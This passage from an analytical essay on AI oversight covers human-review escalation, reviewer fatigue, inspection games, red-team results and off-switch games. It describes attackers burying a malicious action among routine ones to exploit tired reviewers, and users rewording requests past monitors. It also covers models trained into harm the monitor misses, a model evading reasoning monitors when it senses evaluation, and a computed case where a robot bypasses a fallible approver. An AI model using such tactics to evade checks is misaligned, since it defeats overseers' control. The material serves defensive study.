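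$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\big).$$

With a capacity $C$ of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions after 35 reviews and 20% after 65.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. He labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. An automated guard scored each action, let through those that scored below a threshold and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer.

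| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two-thirds. Each harmless action sent to a tired reviewer makes them more likely to miss later dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 routine ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

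Turan stresses that these results come from a model and have not yet been tested in a human study. More escalation eventually lowers safety in the model because he assumed that reviewers tire as they review more actions. The safest shares of actions to escalate also depend on the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. If nearly all actions were harmless, as in ordinary coding, a reviewer with the same capacity should probably see a much smaller share.

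Data on how people approve requests support the decline but suggest that the starting point is far too optimistic. The next table applies the formula for a check's greatest possible value to the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. It assumes that blocking a command costs 10 and that the testers also rejected 3% of harmless requests, which is about the share of all requests that Claude Code users reject.

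| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless ones rejected | Greatest value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the check in the worked example | 90% | 5% | 8.4 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Tester after fifty requests | 5% | 3% | 0.2 |

The testers' detection rate falls to less than a third of its starting level, but the value of asking them falls to a seventh. By the end, they reject dangerous commands almost as rarely as harmless ones. An approval prompt that takes a minute of a developer's time and is worth 0.2 units is hard to justify, unless a missed harm would be far worse than 1,000 units.

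Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. To simulate people with different attitudes to risk, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. It rated 87 of the 125 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. Whether asking a person changes the decision may therefore depend on who is asked.

### A price that changes by the hour

A careful reviewer's time is also limited, and its price depends on who else is waiting. Suppose a reviewer can handle $\mu$ cases an hour and $\lambda$ arrive, both at random. In the standard model of such a queue, one additional case adds a total of

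$$\frac{\mu}{(\mu-\lambda)^2}$$

hours of waiting, counting its own and the delay to everyone behind it. The next table is for a reviewer who handles twelve cases an hour and is as accurate as the check in the worked example. It charges 0.05 units for each minute that an output waits, ignores the reviewer's pay, and assumes that stopping costs 10.

| Cases arriving per hour | Wait for one case | Total waiting it adds | Price of a review | Probability of harm at which review is best |
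|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.4 | 0.11% to 8.3% |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.0 | 0.17% to 7.8% |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 4.0 | 0.50% to 5.1% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 9.0 | Never |

Whether an overseer should ask a person to review an output depends partly on how many cases are arriving. At six cases per hour, it should ask for a review whether the probability of harm is 0.3% or 6%. At nine per hour, it should let the 0.3% output continue and stop the 6% output without asking. A rule that sends every case above a fixed score to a person doesn't adjust for the arrival rate, so it sends the most cases when each one causes the longest delays.

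Switching to a fallback model can reduce the reviewer's workload. If switching costs 3, a review by this person is worth at most about 2.5, so at nine cases an hour the overseer should switch or let the output continue. At six cases an hour, review is still the best option between about 0.13% and 1.8%.

Human review is less of a burden when nobody has to wait for the verdict. With the self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues, for example, a long review queue matters mainly if the misuse is still going on. The priority scores let reviewers start with the most serious cases, and Claude adds a one-sentence explanation that can save them time on each case. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

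Turan suggests, as future work, that guards should escalate based on the expected benefit of a review and the attention the reviewer has left, instead of the risk score alone. Under such a rule, the benefit needed to justify a review could also fall during the day. If a reviewer can do 25 careful reviews a day and the overseer expects 40 cases by evening that would benefit more from review, it should not use one on a marginal case at ten in the morning. If ten reviews are left at five o'clock and few more cases are expected, the same case is worth reviewing.

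## Can a model or its user learn to avoid the trigger?

The value-of-information calculations so far assume that the overseer's rule doesn't change the probability of harm, $P(z)$, or the probability that a harmful output gets a particular score, $P(e \mid z)$. But users and trained models can respond to the rule, and the overseer's past data may then be a poor guide to what they will do next.

A user can keep rewording a request until the monitor lets it pass. Training can reward a model for low monitor scores, which may teach it either to do less harm or to do only the harm that the monitor misses. A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is watching. These problems need different remedies. A user can lose an account, for example, but a penalty affects a model only if it feeds into training or the model considers it while reasoning.

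### Users who adapt to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (2015) models a user's response as a game. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, the Contestant, can then spend effort or money to change the features it reads. The Jury therefore needs a classifier that still works after people have changed their features.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example. The Jury wants to accept everyone who scores at least 50, and people will make the effort to raise their score by up to two points. If the Jury publishes a threshold of 50, people at 48 and 49 also get in. A threshold of 52 gives perfect accuracy, but people at 50 and 51, who already qualified, must now make that effort too.

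Anthropic's safety margin has a similar side effect, because users with harmless requests near the boundary may have to reword them. A false-alarm rate measured after users adapt does not include that effort. Rewording also takes little effort, so a margin wide enough to stop determined users would probably block many harmless requests.

*Strategic Classification* proves that, in general, even approximating the best classifier for this game is NP-hard. For one natural class of costs, though, the Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best result. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) considers a weaker goal, a classifier that is only locally optimal.

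The overseer could keep the rule secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the people being classified have to estimate a hidden classifier from examples. A chatbot's users can do this too, because they can learn something about the rule from each answer or refusal. If a check caught 90% of harmful requests and each new wording were an independent attempt, it would stop only about 35% of users who made ten attempts.

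### What red-teamers found

Red-teamers attack a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues had them attack the four versions of Anthropic's weapons safeguards compared earlier. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight target questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
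|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads every exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives.

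The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the last version were no better than the first, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 1 would occur about one time in seven. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards for red-teamers between some rounds. Bounties don't reveal every attack, either. Experts outside the programme found attacks on the third system that worked across the target questions, though only with substantial effort.

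A determined attacker may succeed even if the success rate per attempt is low, because they need to find a vulnerability only once and can then reuse or share it.

Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. An overseer can use error rates from fixed collections of prompts to estimate the value of checks on ordinary traffic, but shouldn't assume that the same rates apply to someone who is searching for prompts the checks miss.

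### An inspection game

Even an imperfect check can prevent harm if the risk of detection discourages people from trying. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as a statistical test in which the party being inspected can manipulate the data. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the theory to arms control and to ticket checks on public transport in Munich.

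Suppose that undetected harm gains a user $G$, detected harm costs the user $F$, and behaving well yields 0. If $D$ is the probability of detection, attempting harm has an expected payoff of

$$(1-D)\,G - D\,F.$$

The expected gain from a harmful output is negative when $D > G/(G+F)$, where $D$ is the probability of detection, $G$ is the gain if the harm goes undetected, and $F$ is the loss if it is detected. If $G = 1$ and $F = 4$, $D$ has to exceed 20%. A check that catches 90% of harmful outputs achieves this if the overseer runs it on a random sample of slightly more than 22.2% of outputs.

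| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed | Share of outputs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | Checking everything is not enough |
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 22% |
| 19 | 5% | 5.6% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.1% |

The ordinary rule would reject many of these checks. In the worked example, running a check loses 0.5 units. Checks also wrongly stop 5% of safe outputs, losing 10 units each time, so checking a safe output loses 1 unit on average. If random checks deter all harm, every check is on a safe output and none improves a decision. But if the overseer stops checking, attempting harm becomes worthwhile again.

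The policy as a whole has an expected loss of about 0.22 units per output. Suppose a monitor gives a group of outputs a 0.05% probability of harm. Under the ordinary rule, the overseer lets them continue, at an expected loss of 0.50 units each, because a check is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 0.11%. But if all that harm is deliberate and random checks deter it, checking 22% of the group at random cuts the expected loss by more than half. With deterrence, random checks are worthwhile whenever more than about 0.022% of outputs would otherwise be harmful.

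A strategic user will also try to keep outputs' scores low. If the overseer checks only outputs above a threshold, anyone who can stay below it faces no risk. The random checks therefore have to cover outputs that look safe, which can require many more calls to the classifier. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Adding a random 22% of the rest would bring the total to 26.5%, nearly five times as many calls. If the penalty were 99 times the gain, fewer random checks would be needed, and the total would rise only to about 6.5%.

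### Why the overseer has to commit

An overseer that decides afresh each time will be tempted to stop checking once everyone behaves. Users can then gain from causing harm, which makes checking worthwhile again. Neither always checking nor never checking is stable, so in the game's only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. In the example, the overseer checks 22% of outputs and 0.11% are harmful, provided enough users are willing to attempt harm. At that rate of harm, the overseer's average loss is about 1.12 units per output whether or not it checks. This is five times its loss if it commits to random checks in advance.

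Without commitment, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce harm in this equilibrium. If the penalty doubled from 4 to 8, the overseer would check only about 12% of outputs, and the harmful share would stay at 0.11% because it depends only on the overseer's costs. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same effect when a model and its auditor respond to each other's behaviour, because a penalty that makes the model more reliable also gives the auditor less reason to check.

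In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, lawful behaviour can be an equilibrium if the inspector credibly announces a policy beforehand, but not if the inspector only decides each time whether to inspect. The overseer should therefore publish the rate of random checks, but not which outputs it will check.

Inspectors catch fewer people when their checks are predictable, as happened in Munich. Newspapers reported in 1997 that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, whereas in the model's equilibrium they cover all of it. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

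### When deterrence does not apply

Random checks can't deter mistakes. An agent that deletes "old_build" because it wrongly thinks the folder is disposable isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. Suppose again that 0.05% of outputs are harmful, but four-fifths of that harm is accidental. The loss per output would then be about 0.54 units with random checks, including the accidents they miss, and 0.50 with no checks. The ordinary rule is the better guide when most harm is accidental.

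Deterrence also requires a large enough penalty. A user who can open a new account in a minute loses little when the overseer closes the old one. If checking catches 90% of harmful outputs, even checking every output won't deter a user when the penalty is less than a ninth of the gain. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon may value that help so highly that no available penalty would deter them. The overseer then has to block the harmful output rather than rely on deterrence.

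*Timely inspection and deterrence* studies violations that an inspector must detect within a "critical time" for an agreement to serve its purpose. A review the next morning might deter a user from misusing a chatbot, but for an irreversible command, the critical time ends when the command runs.

### Training against the monitor

Training can affect a model much as the risk of losing an account affects a user, by making some outputs more likely and others less. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" for a model only in this sense, without implying that it thinks about rewards.

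Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 training outputs are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. If training penalises flagged outputs until they disappear, the number of harmful outputs falls by 90%, but the monitor misses all 10 that remain. If the harmful outputs also earned a reward, for instance by cheating to pass a test, training might replace the 90 with more of the kind the monitor misses.

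The number of flags falls either way, so the developer can't use it to tell which of these has happened. The drop can also mislead an overseer later. In the worked example, an output's probability of harm drops from 0.5% to about 0.05% if the check doesn't flag it. But if training has removed every kind of harm that the check detects, an output that passes is still about 0.5% likely to be harmful. The check then has no value, because its only flags are false alarms.

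Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid this by training the monitor as well. One model writes code, another audits it, and a controller keeps adjusting the rewards for both based on which have led to the best combined results. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this training reduced confident wrong answers on programming problems by as much as 52% compared with the best alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, the reduction was 32% compared with a fixed reward. When they trained the code-writing model without an auditor, it learned to avoid errors by declining almost every problem.

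These results concern accuracy, not safety. Researchers can run a program to see whether it works, so their measure of success doesn't depend on the auditor. Many harms have no such test, and a developer who trains a model and its monitor together may not notice if both get worse.

### Learning from interruptions

Stopping a model during training can also teach it to avoid situations where it gets stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

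A safely interruptible agent eventually learns to act as if no one will interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning method. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the method called Q-learning moves its estimate of that action's value towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ next and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action the agent actually takes. If an overseer forces a poor action, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the step before, but Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent still explores enough, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too.

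Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies these methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible in their standard form, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

A developer can penalise harm that an independent review has confirmed, while keeping the interruption itself out of the reward. This addresses the apparent conflict between safe interruptibility and deterrence, which requires that the model be penalised when harm is detected. Deleting interrupted runs from the training data isn't a reliable way to keep interruptions out of the reward, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias.

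### When an AI benefits from an off switch

Inspection games assume that the two sides want different things. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that wants what its user wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the user, with 0 for switching off. If the user always decides correctly, the robot's gain from asking is

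$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The gain from asking the user first is never negative, for the same reason that the value of free information never is. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while asking is worth 9 because the user blocks the harmful case.

The gain from asking depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability $\epsilon$ in either case, asking is worth $9-14\epsilon$, which is less than the value of acting at once when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 36%. With the error rates assumed earlier for Anthropic's testers after fifty requests, asking is worth about 3.98, so a robot that maximised this value would bypass them, though by a very small margin. A robot that is certain of $U$ should defer only if the user never errs. *The AI off-switch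 problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the user is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that private information can be a problem even when the user is perfectly rational. In its example, an AI has code for deleting files that works on either an old or a new operating system. The AI knows which system the code suits, but only the user knows which is running.

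| Code | Value if the old system is running | Value if the new system is running |
|---|---|---|
| For the old system | +3 | −1 |
| For the new system | −5 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the user should approve only on the new system, for an average value of 1. Under the best policy without communication, the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks about new-system code, for an average value of 1.75.

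If the AI could tell the user which kind of code it had, the user could decide correctly every time, and the average would rise to 2. An approval prompt should therefore include what the agent has learned as well as the command. But Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication, or a better-informed user, can sometimes make the AI defer less. Both papers assume that asking carries no penalty and that the AI aims to benefit the user, which developers can't take for granted in a trained model.

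### Models that infer they are watched

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task. It notes that metagaming isn't harmful in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, and that a model may stop stating it legibly in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

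If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test underestimates harm. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never causes harm in those. If the measured rate of harm is 0.05%, the rate when the model doesn't think it is being tested is 0.25%, five times as high. In the worked example, the overseer would let an output continue at the lower rate but check it at the higher one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

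### Keeping the monitor useful

Random checks on ordinary work help with this problem if the model can't tell which outputs the overseer will check. They also measure the harm that the monitor misses. An overseer that examines only high-scoring outputs never sees that harm, but a random sample of low-scoring outputs can show whether the monitor has stopped working.

Independent monitors make it harder for a user to find a harmful request that gets through. If a harmful request has a 10% chance of passing one monitor, the user needs ten attempts on average. Adding a second, equally good monitor raises the average to 100 if the two monitors' errors are independent. Developers should measure that independence on attacks as well as on ordinary traffic, because attackers look for cases where both monitors fail.

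Developers can also retrain a monitor on the misses they find. They then need new cases to test whether it has improved in general or has only learned those examples. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier.

At least one monitor's scores should stay out of the model's training reward. Developers can use one monitor for training and keep another for measurement. If the training monitor stops flagging outputs while the other still finds harm, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering the first. But the second monitor gradually loses its independence if developers keep choosing the model versions that score best on it.

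An overseer might also let users or agents earn less frequent checks through good behaviour. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study a related problem, in which a company pays for a drug trial and can stop it whenever the results look good. They show how to set rewards so that a company with an ineffective drug can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops the trial. If the trial costs 1, the regulator can pay 20 when an e-process reaches 20, because with an ineffective drug that happens at most 5% of the time.

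This rule protects against someone who chooses a lucky moment to stop. It assumes the drug doesn't change during the trial, but a user or a model can behave well until checks become rare and then misbehave. An overseer that rewards a good record with fewer checks should therefore still check trusted users and models often enough to deter misbehavior.
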